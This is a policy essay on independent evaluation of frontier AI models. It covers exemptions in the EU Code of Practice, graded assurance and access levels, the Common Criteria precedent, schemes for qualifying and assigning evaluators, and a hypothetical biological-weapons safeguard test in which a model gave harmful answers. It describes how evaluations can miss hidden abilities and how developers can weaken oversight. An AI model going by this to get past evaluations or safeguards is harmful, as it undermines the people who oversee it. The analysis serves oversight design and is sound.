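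The developer has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

This is a sensible way to save effort. A cheaper version of a well-studied model may not need another full evaluation, and scarce evaluators can spend their time on the most capable new models, which will usually score too high to qualify for the exemption. The weakness is that the exemption relies on what the developer knows. Outside evaluators are there largely to find what the developer has missed, but here the developer can do without them because it knows of no problem. Benchmarks only partly make up for this. The copy of the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies benchmarks of general ability and of abilities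 specific to the risk, but a new model could match the old one on both and still be easier to talk out of a refusal.

The reference model may never have had an external evaluation either. It can qualify because it was on the market by July 2025, or because its developer completed the full assessment after failing to find an evaluator. On a plain reading of the text, a developer could claim the search exemption for one model and then use that model as the reference for the next, without an outsider testing either.

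#### The search exemption

The second exemption applies when the developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

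That last requirement is a good idea because missing evidence then counts against the model instead of dropping out of the assessment. Unfortunately, the developer decides how much it counts. The exemption also doesn't distinguish between a search that failed because no competent evaluator was free and one that failed because the competent ones disliked the terms. If an evaluator turned down a non-disclosure agreement like the one METR worked under in June 2026, the developer could truthfully tell the AI Office that it had looked and failed to appoint anyone.

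### What interface asked for

Soder and Oueslati (2025) describe external assessment as the most contentious measure in the drafting of the Code. Their position statement for the think tank interface, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, was published on 20 March 2025 in response to the third draft. They argue that tests of general-purpose models leave so much to the tester's discretion that a company with money at stake can easily bias the outcome. EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers, and they see no reason to exempt AI models. They add that small firms building products on these models have no power to demand safety evidence from their suppliers, so these firms would benefit from independent tests.

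Soder and Oueslati wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. They believed this would account for the current shortage of assessors and give new evaluators the certainty they need to enter the market.

A submission in the German lobby register, responding to the same draft, proposed making external assessment optional. It cited a recital of the AI Act that allows internal or external testing. Under this proposal, the Code would only encourage an outside assessment before release, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing models and the developer lacked the expertise to assess them but could find qualified assessors.

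The final text, published in July, lies between the two positions. It includes interface's four-week search, stated as twenty business days, but as an example of sufficient effort rather than a fixed minimum. The "similarly safe" exemption, which interface would not have allowed, resembles the industry condition about additional risks. The text omits the condition about expertise, so a developer can't avoid the duty by employing excellent experts of its own. This omission was probably the most valuable point in the text for supporters of external evaluation, since the largest developers could nearly always have claimed an exemption based on expertise. None of this proves that either submission influenced the drafters.

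A week after publication, Soder and Prović summarised the result as external evaluations "under specific circumstances". This slightly understates the duty, which applies unless the developer qualifies for an exemption. The more readily the AI Office accepts developers' comparisons and searches, the more accurate the summary becomes.

### The White House accord

In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment under the White House accord of September 2026 as "independent assessments of our safety controls". Neither this phrase nor the accord's own phrase about an independent auditor or evaluator defines who qualifies. A review of a company's written procedures might satisfy both phrases without anyone testing a model.

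OpenAI picked its own first four assessors in November, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company could set different access and time for each. The terms might differ because the evaluators are doing different jobs, or because the company is keeping certain evaluators away from certain things. An outsider can tell which only if the company publishes the terms and its reasons for them.

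Unpublished criteria are worse still. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish a separate framework for evaluating AI models, after reviewing it with several large developers. Critics worry that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Secrecy harms a flexible regime more than a fixed one, because a developer that can't see the reasoning behind a judgment can't tell flexibility from favouritism.

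### The invented submission

A reviewer under flexible entry would first ask the developer what the biological weapons test is supposed to prove, and the decision whether to accept the test would depend heavily on the answer.

| The developer's claim | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|
| The model lacks dangerous knowledge | Unsuitable, because the safeguards were on |
| The safeguards stop all but one plain request in a thousand | Suitable, and it counts against the claim |
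| The safeguards hold against a determined attacker | Too weak to support the claim, though the four harmful answers count against it |
| The developer's own tests were sound | Unsuitable, since nothing suggests that the evaluator reran or reviewed them |

In the second row, a short test with a single try per question is enough to refute the claim, provided that the evaluator graded the answers correctly. If the true rate of harmful answers were one in a thousand, and the 200 questions were a fair sample, only about one test in 18,000 would produce four or more harmful answers. To support a claim that the safeguards hold against attackers, an evaluator would have to look hard for ways through them and consider what an ordinary user might achieve by persisting, and this evaluator apparently did neither.

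The fee and the two former employees matter less here because the finding is unwelcome to the company that paid for it. A reviewer should worry about both much more if the result were no harmful answers in 200. Flexible entry can take account of this difference, whereas a fixed list of conditions normally applies equally to welcome and unwelcome findings.

The developer could exploit the flexibility by choosing its claim after seeing the result. It might claim only that the safeguards stop at least nine in ten plain requests, which the test supports, and hope readers find this reassuring. To prevent that, the regime would have to require developers to register their claims before testing starts.

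The invented test would almost certainly fall short of the EU Code's requirements, so a developer with a duty to get an external evaluation for biological risk would still need one. The test lasted ten working days, while the Code sets out 20 business days, including design and analysis, as appropriate for most risks. Under the Code, evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. But the Code's exemptions would have let the developer skip the outside test if the new model scored no higher than an older one on a few benchmarks and the developer knew of no relevant difference, in which case the four harmful answers might never have been found.

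## The case for levels instead of a single threshold

A standard with fixed conditions would have excluded METR's June findings on GPT-5.6 Sol because of one clause in a contract. A more flexible standard could have accepted them, but accepted results would look much alike, so only people who had read the report would know how far to trust the findings. A standard with levels accepts both strong and weak evaluations and labels each with its level, so a hospital or ministry choosing a model can see how thoroughly evaluators looked for problems.

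The basic argument for levels is that a single threshold discards information about how good an evaluation is. Two evaluations of almost equal quality get opposite treatment if they fall just either side of it, and a month of queries is treated the same as a year inside the company if both pass. Once an evaluation has passed, the developer has no reason to offer more access. The threshold is also hard to set, because hardly any current evaluation would pass a high one, and passing a low one would mean little. With levels, a regime can ask every company for a low level today and ask for a higher one from those with the most dangerous models.

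Levels can also show readers what the evaluator took on trust, which is probably their greatest advantage. "We found nothing dangerous" is much stronger evidence from an evaluator who would have noticed the company hiding something than from one who relied on the company's word. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance for a similar reason.

### The AI Assurance Levels

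The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which date from January 2026, apply this idea to audits of AI developers. In these audits, outsiders use non-public information to check the developer's safety and security claims. The level shows how confident the auditor is in the conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | Scope | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | One AI system and the decisions about it | Most of what the company says |
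| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals; safety cases, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across departments | One or more systems, and company practice more broadly | That the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | Everything the company does, by default | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
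| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, site inspections at short notice, several separately chosen audit teams | The whole company, including its computing hardware | Very little, since the company may be trying to cheat |

The main concern behind the scale is that an audit can be right about the system it examined and wrong about the company. An auditor might find that a developer's main chatbot is well controlled without examining the internal version, with wider permissions, that staff use. Or the developer might loosen a filter the week after the audit. An AAL-1 auditor accepts both risks and can conclude only something like "in three weeks of queries, we found no sign that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack". Such an audit would catch a model that writes working attack code when an evaluator uses standard methods, but would miss abilities that take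 skill to draw out and anything the company chose to conceal.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it won't expose a secret training run, because the auditor still assumes good faith. An AAL-3 auditor has enough access to catch most concealment, and could report that the developer carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to look for loopholes.

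They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The latter might include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 a million dollars or more, and the higher levels several million a year. The largest developers could easily afford any of these, so any that stop at AAL-1 are more likely to be avoiding disclosure and delay than the expense.

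The designers concede that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other fields. They include it because the public still learns more from it than from a company's assessment of itself. The main assumption behind any graded regime is that weak evidence is better than none if it is labeled honestly.

### Grading access alone

An assurance level combines access, time, method and the auditor's independence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades only what the developer gives the evaluator, along three dimensions. It starts from the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

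The first is access to the model. Black-box access lets the evaluator query the model and sometimes read its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and may let the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further, on their own data. White-box access shows the model's full internal activity and lets the evaluator set the goal of the extra training.

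Information is a separate dimension from access, because an evaluator can have extensive access to a model and know nothing about how the developer made it. Information covers the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. For the developer's own tests, minimal information might be an attestation (a formal statement) that the developer's results don't contradict the evaluator's. Substantial information would include a description of the methods and the sample sizes, and comprehensive information would include the full reports and transcripts.

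The remaining dimension is time. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses with tools they already have. With 20 business days or more, they can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three Access Levels:

- AL1 gives black-box access, including versions without safety training and the ability to switch off safety filters. The evaluator gets basic information about the model, somewhat more about its safeguards, and at least 20 business days.
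- AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the responses of the safety filters, and a detailed description of the developer's own testing methods. The minimum time stays the same.
- AL3 adds full access to the internals, complete internal test reports, the data used for safety training, and more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for very large jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. They also match the levels to the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the Code is open to other readings, and that meeting one of these standards may not be enough to comply with it.

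#### What more access changes

More access should reduce both false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where the evaluator overestimates an ability. These test errors are separate from a regime's errors in deciding which evaluations to accept, but a false negative can easily lead to a false admission when the developer cites the test as proof of safety.

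Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who can only prompt the model and read its answers would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can also see the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that the model's safety training has suppressed. False positives become less common mainly because evaluators with more time and background information can repeat a surprising result and look for an ordinary explanation.

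Greater access also increases the security risk. An outsider may be able to use word probabilities to work out details of the model's design that the company wants to keep secret. Someone who has fine-tuned a model to be dangerous, or studied the gaps in its filters, knows things that would help an attacker. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting what each person can see, and using accounts that expire. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach".

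The case is strongest for AL2, since companies have already granted several of its elements in at least some cases. AL3 is more speculative. The evidence that white-box methods find hidden behaviour comes from open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had used white-box access to a closed model. The benefits probably carry over to closed models, but nobody had yet measured them there against the security risks.

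Combining three dimensions into one number also has a drawback. Charnock and colleagues say that deeper access can partly make up for a short test, but also that the dimensions don't really substitute for each other. An evaluator with full access to the internals for one week and one with query access for two months are in very different positions, and neither fits neatly on the scale. Formally, AL2 requires everything in AL1, so the weakest dimension decides the level. A regime that used the scale would do better to publish all three ratings than only the lowest.

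### The Common Criteria precedent

The computer security field has used graded evaluations for decades. The Common Criteria is an international standard for testing products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. The vendor writes a Security Target, which describes what the product does and which parts will be evaluated. An accredited private laboratory tests the product against that document. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

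Traditionally, each Common Criteria certificate came with an Evaluation Assurance Level from EAL1 to EAL7. According to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), the level describes the depth and rigour of the evaluation. A higher level means that evaluators examined the product's claims more thoroughly, not that the product has more security features. The AALs have a similar purpose.

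Governments wanted to avoid repeating each other's work, so they agreed to accept certificates from abroad. In the *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) planned to recognise certificates at EAL1 through EAL4. Laboratories needed accreditation or an official mandate, national bodies had to oversee them, and members planned to reassess those bodies at least every five years. Even so, the *Arrangement* states that no written criteria could "cover every eventuality" and that evaluators would often have to rely on professional judgement.

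A new arrangement replaced this one on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by BSI, the German federal office for information security. The CCRA's *Certified Products* page states that members still recognise evaluations up to EAL4 if they follow a *collaborative Protection Profile*, a specification for one type of product that governments, vendors and laboratories write together. Without such a profile, recognition stops at EAL2, so the common summary of the change as a cut from EAL4 to EAL2 is only partly right. A vendor can still get an EAL5 certificate without a profile, but other members only have to treat it as EAL2.

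The members' reasons are in the CCRA's *Vision Statement*, which their management committee agreed in September 2012. It sets out the goal of making ordinary commercial products more secure without severely affecting their price or availability, and calls for more standardisation so that results would be "reasonable, comparable, reproducible". When it published the statement, the CCRA (2012) reported that all members supported the shared profiles but two opposed the EAL2 limit.

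Critics suspected that distrust was the reason. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blog post from a company that evaluates products under the standard, concluded that some nations no longer trusted each other's certificates at levels they used to accept. A year later, atsec (2013) blamed the lack of clear rules about the technical competence of laboratories and national bodies, and weak procedures for overseeing them. The 2013 post also noted that none of the 119 Protection Profiles then listed was a collaborative one. atsec had a commercial interest in the outcome, but its explanation is compatible with the official one. If two laboratories do very different work at EAL4, their EAL4 certificates are neither comparable nor a good basis for trust.

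The United States went further and retired the levels altogether, according to *SoK*, a study of how these evaluations fail (Patel, 2026). The American scheme now evaluates every product of a given type against the same profile, "no more and no less". After long experience with a graded system, the country went back to something like a single threshold for each type of product. Levels remained in use elsewhere, though. The security company jtsec counted that in 2019 about 37% of new certificates followed a profile without any level, while 41% were at EAL4 or above.

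This history is a problem for the upper AALs, because deeper evaluations leave more to the evaluator's judgement. A foreign government therefore has less reason to assume that its own experts would have reached the same result. AAL-4 is meant to matter most between countries that distrust each other, yet Common Criteria members struggled to agree on far less. The proposal partly anticipates this by calling for several audit teams with no shared dependencies, and possibly for representatives of several countries. If each government can send its own people, it doesn't have to trust anyone else's certificate. The same history suggests that, at the lower levels, a shared test procedure can do more for mutual trust than a grade. An AI regime could specify the tests for each risk at AAL-1 and AAL-2, and leave the auditor more freedom above that.

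### Who decides the level

Somebody has to choose the target level and confirm that the evaluation reached it. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor usually chose the level, but a national body reviewed the result before issuing the certificate. Neither AI scale has a complete equivalent of this arrangement.

Charnock and colleagues expect companies to choose the Access Level after considering their model's risks. This means the developer would judge how risky its own model is, as under the Frontier Model Forum's approach. Confirming the level is easier because it is largely a list of what the evaluator received, and the evaluator knows whether it could switch off the filters and how many days it had. If both sides publish that list, any reader can work out the level.

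An assurance level is harder to confirm because it depends on how good the work was. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors, and AAL-3 adds an oversight body that sees the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. AAL-1 has no such check. An evaluator that assigns its own level has a reason to be generous, since clients would rather pay for a higher label. Most evidence in the next few years will probably be at or near AAL-1, where labels are checked least.

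In the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses both the level and the boundary of the evaluation. Patel describes certificates that quietly leave out features customers rely on, and Security Targets that assign an important function, such as checking users' identity, to a product outside the boundary. A thorough evaluation can therefore still miss important functions. A developer could similarly buy a thorough audit of only its best-behaved model. The broad scope of AAL-3 and AAL-4 directly addresses this problem, but an AAL-1 label would have to name the system it covers.

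### Whether readers take a low level for a pass

If the public hears only that a model "passed an external audit", the grading achieves nothing, and a regime that accepted weak evidence in good faith helps to mislead people. Nobody seems to have tested how readers understand the AALs. The closest evidence comes from Patel, a former product evaluator at an accredited American laboratory.

Many certificates require a "vulnerability analysis". In evaluations against a profile, Patel explains, the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses and then tries the likely ones, assuming an attacker with limited time and standard equipment. A buyer may picture skilled attackers spending weeks on the product. The published documents make the limits clear, but buyers mostly see the word "certified". Patel didn't survey buyers and makes no claim about how often they misunderstand, so this is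 an experienced evaluator's judgement, though a plausible one.

Readers can also trust a high level too much. Researchers found a serious cryptographic flaw known as ROCA in chips certified at high assurance levels, where the evaluation had claimed resistance to very capable attackers. A level can also go out of date. After a security update, a product is no longer the exact version that the laboratory tested, so its owner has to choose between the certified version and the safer one. According to *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), the United States kept certified products on its list for two years, while other countries kept them for five. AI developers may change a model or its filters within weeks. The AALs address this at AAL-3, where a certificate automatically lapses after an important change, but results at low levels will probably go out of date fastest.

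A regime could reduce the misunderstanding by never printing a level on its own. The sample AAL-1 conclusion about three weeks of queries is a good model because it puts the time, the access and the finding in one sentence, so a press officer would have to cut the sentence deliberately to leave any of them out. A regime could also forbid developers to call a result at the lowest level an "audit", as some other fields do.

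### Whether developers settle at the bottom

The Common Criteria record is more encouraging on this question. In jtsec's figures for 2019, fewer than 2% of new certificates were at EAL1, about 15% at EAL2, only 4% at EAL3 and 20% at EAL4. Among more recent certificates, the CCRA's official *Certified Products List* also shows a drop from EAL2 to EAL3, with 20 products at EAL1, 255 at EAL2 and 102 at EAL3, including those that met some extra requirements.

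So vendors didn't rush to the lowest level. Many stopped at EAL2, the highest level recognized abroad without a shared profile, and comparatively few paid for EAL3. The figures don't show why, but an obvious explanation is that going further costs more and adds little recognition. *Chain of trust* (2024) found that half of all active certificates were at EAL4 or above, and that smartcards made up 72% of these. Presumably the banks and governments that buy smartcards insist on a high level.

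AI developers would move up the levels only as far as someone gives them a reason to. At present, a recommendation from the scale's designers is a weak reason. A regulator, insurer or large customer would give them a stronger one by accepting AAL-1 for small models and requiring AAL-2 for the most advanced. Without such a requirement, most developers would probably stop at whichever level let them say that outsiders had checked their models.

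### The invented submission

The biological weapons test falls below the lowest Access Level (AL1), and no missing information could change that. The evaluator had ten working days, half the minimum for AL1. The safeguards also stayed on, while AL1 includes a version of the model without safety training and the ability to turn off the filters. Some real evaluations would also fall short of AL1. According to Charnock and colleagues, the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

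The test's assurance level is less certain, because the AALs describe typical access and don't set a strict minimum. Two weeks with one version of the model is little access for AAL-1. The level depends on whether the developer gave the evaluator any non-public information about the system and the decisions around it, such as how the safeguards work or who approved the release. If it did, a lenient grader could award AAL-1 for a narrow conclusion about plain requests to the protected model. The test has no level if the evaluator had only query access, because it then learned only what any customer with an early account could have learned.

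But a level mainly describes how thorough an evaluation was, and the four harmful answers are evidence against the safeguards even if the evaluation was brief. A standard with levels therefore needs a category below its lowest level for evidence that can reveal a problem but can't show that the safeguards work. Otherwise the lowest level is just another fixed minimum, and the standard excludes the four answers.

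## The case for a public body that qualifies and assigns evaluators

Somebody still has to apply a checklist, a stated purpose or a scale of levels. In the schemes described so far, that is usually the developer or the evaluator, and both have an interest in the result. The developer can choose a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator benefits from a definition of "qualified" that it already meets. Evaluators wrote AEF-1, for example. There is no sign that they tilted it in their own favour, but a new competitor has only their assurance that they didn't.

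In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue that publicly accountable bodies should play a bigger part where companies and outside evaluators both have such motives. The paper is mainly about who should design tests, but the same motives affect people who run and interpret them. It also cites a comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that public bodies, or private ones appointed by the state, tended to do more of the work where the risks were high and the information was sensitive.

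A public body could take over any or all of three powers: deciding who is qualified, choosing which evaluator examines which model, and paying for the evaluation. Deciding who is qualified keeps out sham evaluators, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one on the approved list. Suppose a regulator has approved ten evaluators, whose chances of finding a certain flaw are evenly spread from 50% to 95%. A developer that knows which evaluator is weakest can hire it every time, leaving a 50% chance that the flaw is found. If the regulator picks the evaluator at random instead, that chance rises to 72.5% without any evaluator getting better at testing.

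### The European Union's scoring system

The EU's Code of Practice leaves the words "qualified" and "independent" largely open to interpretation. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that checks whether developers comply with the AI Act, wants to define them more precisely through a system for scoring evaluators. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and on 21 October published a report on the discussion.

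The European Commission proposes to judge evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators would need expertise in the subject, such as biology or computer security, and the skills to assess systemic risks. Independence would depend on whether the developer has influence over the evaluator's management, money or operations. The Office chose 20 organisations for the workshop, and experts from 19 took part. They generally liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying how the scoring works and how to score financial and management independence, which are the hardest parts to quantify. The Office replied at the workshop and again in the written report.

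That report sets out the Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops, so it isn't a binding rule. It will probably influence developers anyway, because the same office judges whether they have met their duties, and a company that hires an evaluator with a poor score would risk a dispute with its regulator.

As with the Access Levels, a single total score could hide a serious weakness. An evaluator that scores nine out of ten for biology and three for independence has the same average as one that scores six for each. The first might do excellent work, but nobody should rely on it when the result favours the developer. Separate minimum scores for expertise and independence would prevent a team's skill from making up for a financial tie to the developer.

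The scores would not change who hires the evaluator. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the requirements apply to evaluators whom developers hire, not to the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model under Article 92(3) of the AI Act. European law therefore already lets a public body choose the evaluator in some cases, though the developer ordinarily does.

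The call also invited people with experience of running high-quality evaluations, so some of the organisations that advised on the scores may later be scored themselves. That is awkward, but the Office would have struggled to find 20 groups that understood the work and had no stake in it. The remedy is to publish the criteria and let people who weren't at the workshop criticise them.

### What California and Illinois ask of an auditor

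California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon wouldn't obviously qualify unless it was part of such an audit.

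Registering is easy. The auditor supplies its name, contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The auditor can redact trade secrets from the procedure. No provision requires the state agency to check an applicant's competence before registering it, and the website must state that registration isn't an endorsement.

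The duties that follow registration are more demanding:

- The auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
- It may not audit anything that it materially designed, built or operated for the same company.
- Staff may not seek a job with the company during the audit, and nobody may work on the audit who had material responsibility for its subject as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.
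- The team must have the skills for the job between them, and must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.
- The report must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and must list whatever the auditor failed to assess and any important gaps in its access.
- The auditor has to keep its supporting documents for ten years and may not punish employees who report it to the authorities.

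Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's standards. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and refer the case to the attorney general. It can also adopt further professional standards. California therefore relies more on investigating complaints than on screening auditors in advance, though the agency could tighten the system without a new law. The auditor delivers its report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

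A companion law, SB 813, comes closer to actually qualifying evaluators. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes a voluntary scheme in which the same agency sets requirements for "independent verification organizations". These organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. The scheme starts in January 2027, two years before the registry has to open.

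California and New York had already imposed transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, but only Illinois requires an outside audit every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the law, SB 315. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones may be less than a company of this size would lose by delaying a release.

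The auditor must be qualified, independent and free of any financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. That is much better for the public than California's private report. But the auditor checks the developer against its own safety framework, so a company that promised little could pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

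Illinois also has the developer retain the auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, which is fair but incomplete, because the developer still chooses who verifies its compliance.

### A clearinghouse or a common fund

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to assign auditors to developers, so that developers would not choose their own. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against clear minimum standards and oversee them directly. It would also collect fees from the industry to support the auditors, including new ones.

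The proposal compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose safety is not left to the manufacturer's word, and with public companies, whose outside auditors are accredited by a board under government oversight. The accounting comparison fits best, because the state also supervises private firms that do the auditing. The Federation prefers supervising private evaluators to having officials test the models, partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. One of them, *Loper Bright*, ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Another, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The Federation argues that if agencies are going to have less independence and expertise, Congress should at least equip them to oversee private auditors.

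The plan's fees are "opt-in", which is a weakness because a developer that dislikes having an auditor imposed on it is the least likely to opt in. The clearinghouse would then supervise the companies that needed it least. Congress could make the fees compulsory or give companies a reason to join, for instance by letting only members sell AI systems to the government.

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a similar separation that would not depend on legislation. Developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, which came to roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies at the time. They compare this with average audit fees in the S&P 500. Companies that invest more would therefore fund more evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers'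 association, would recruit the founding members and provide the initial money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund.

This fund would also decide who is eligible to evaluate. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to show a record of red teaming and good internal security. They also want the fund to keep a list of approved methods that it can update as the technology changes. Evaluators would rotate after a set period so that none grew too close to one company. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

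Koivula and Tlaie's precedent is Germany's TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and a large system of safety inspection grew from it. This history supports their plan better than it supports a federal agency, since business owners acted first. Those owners also had a strong reason to want honest inspections, because a bad boiler could destroy their own factories. An AI developer bears much less of the harm if somebody else uses its model in an attack, and Koivula and Tlaie call for stronger liability laws to change this.

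| Scheme | Who decides who is qualified | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scoring system | The AI Office scores evaluators | The developer | The developer, normally |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditors register themselves; the agency can remove them | The audited company | The audited company |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The law sets conditions | The developer | The developer |
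| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees |
| AI Assessment Fund | The fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund, and donors |

Governments have adopted or begun the schemes in the first three rows, all of which let the company being evaluated hire its own evaluator. The two plans that would change this remain proposals, in large part because of money. In a CNBC interview about the evaluators, most of which are nonprofits, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

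### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required many industrial plants to commission a yearly pollution audit. The regulator certified the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. Gujarat therefore already had public qualification of auditors, but not public assignment or payment.

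The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff later repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants, and the auditors knew that this might happen. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

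Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors missed at least 52 of every 59 violators. Their readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

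The certification of Gujarat's auditors may be the most important detail for the argument about AI. The auditors had the qualifications the state demanded, yet they mostly reported what their clients wanted. A public body that only approves evaluators, as the EU's scoring system would, could get the same result.

#### How far this carries over

The incentives are alike, since in both cases a company commissions a test that might hurt it, and the tester would like to be hired again. But several features of the experiment have a weak equivalent or none in AI safety.

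A pollution reading has a right answer, more or less, and someone can check it by putting a second probe in the same chimney. But two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon because they used different prompts. A repeat check would work well for a fixed list of questions with saved answers, if the developer has kept the exact version of the model. It would work poorly for a study of what volunteers can do with a model's help, because such a study costs far more to repeat and gives noisier results.

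Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas AI evaluation involves much smaller numbers. Few organisations can assess the gravest risks of AI, and a biology team can't take over a test of hacking ability, so a lottery to assign an evaluator might have only two or three candidates. Small numbers also weaken the threat of a recheck. If inspectors recheck one report in five at random, an auditor who falsifies 15 reports has about a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding every recheck, while an AI evaluator who slants two reports a year has a 64% chance. But a public body could recheck a much larger share of so few reports, at least where the test is easy to rerun.

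The problem in Gujarat was also more blatant than anything known about AI evaluators. METR and SecureBio have both published findings that must have been unwelcome to developers. Bias in AI evaluation is more likely to come from a short deadline, a narrow question or a missing version of the model, and developers control most of these. Choosing the evaluator at random doesn't help if the evaluator gets four days and a model that refuses to answer. The assigning body would also have to set the terms of access, which Gujarat's regulator hardly needed to do.

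Finally, the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A regime that copied only the cheapest of them couldn't count on the same improvement. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish plants for a bad report. Honest reports on AI models might have less effect where nobody has to act on them.

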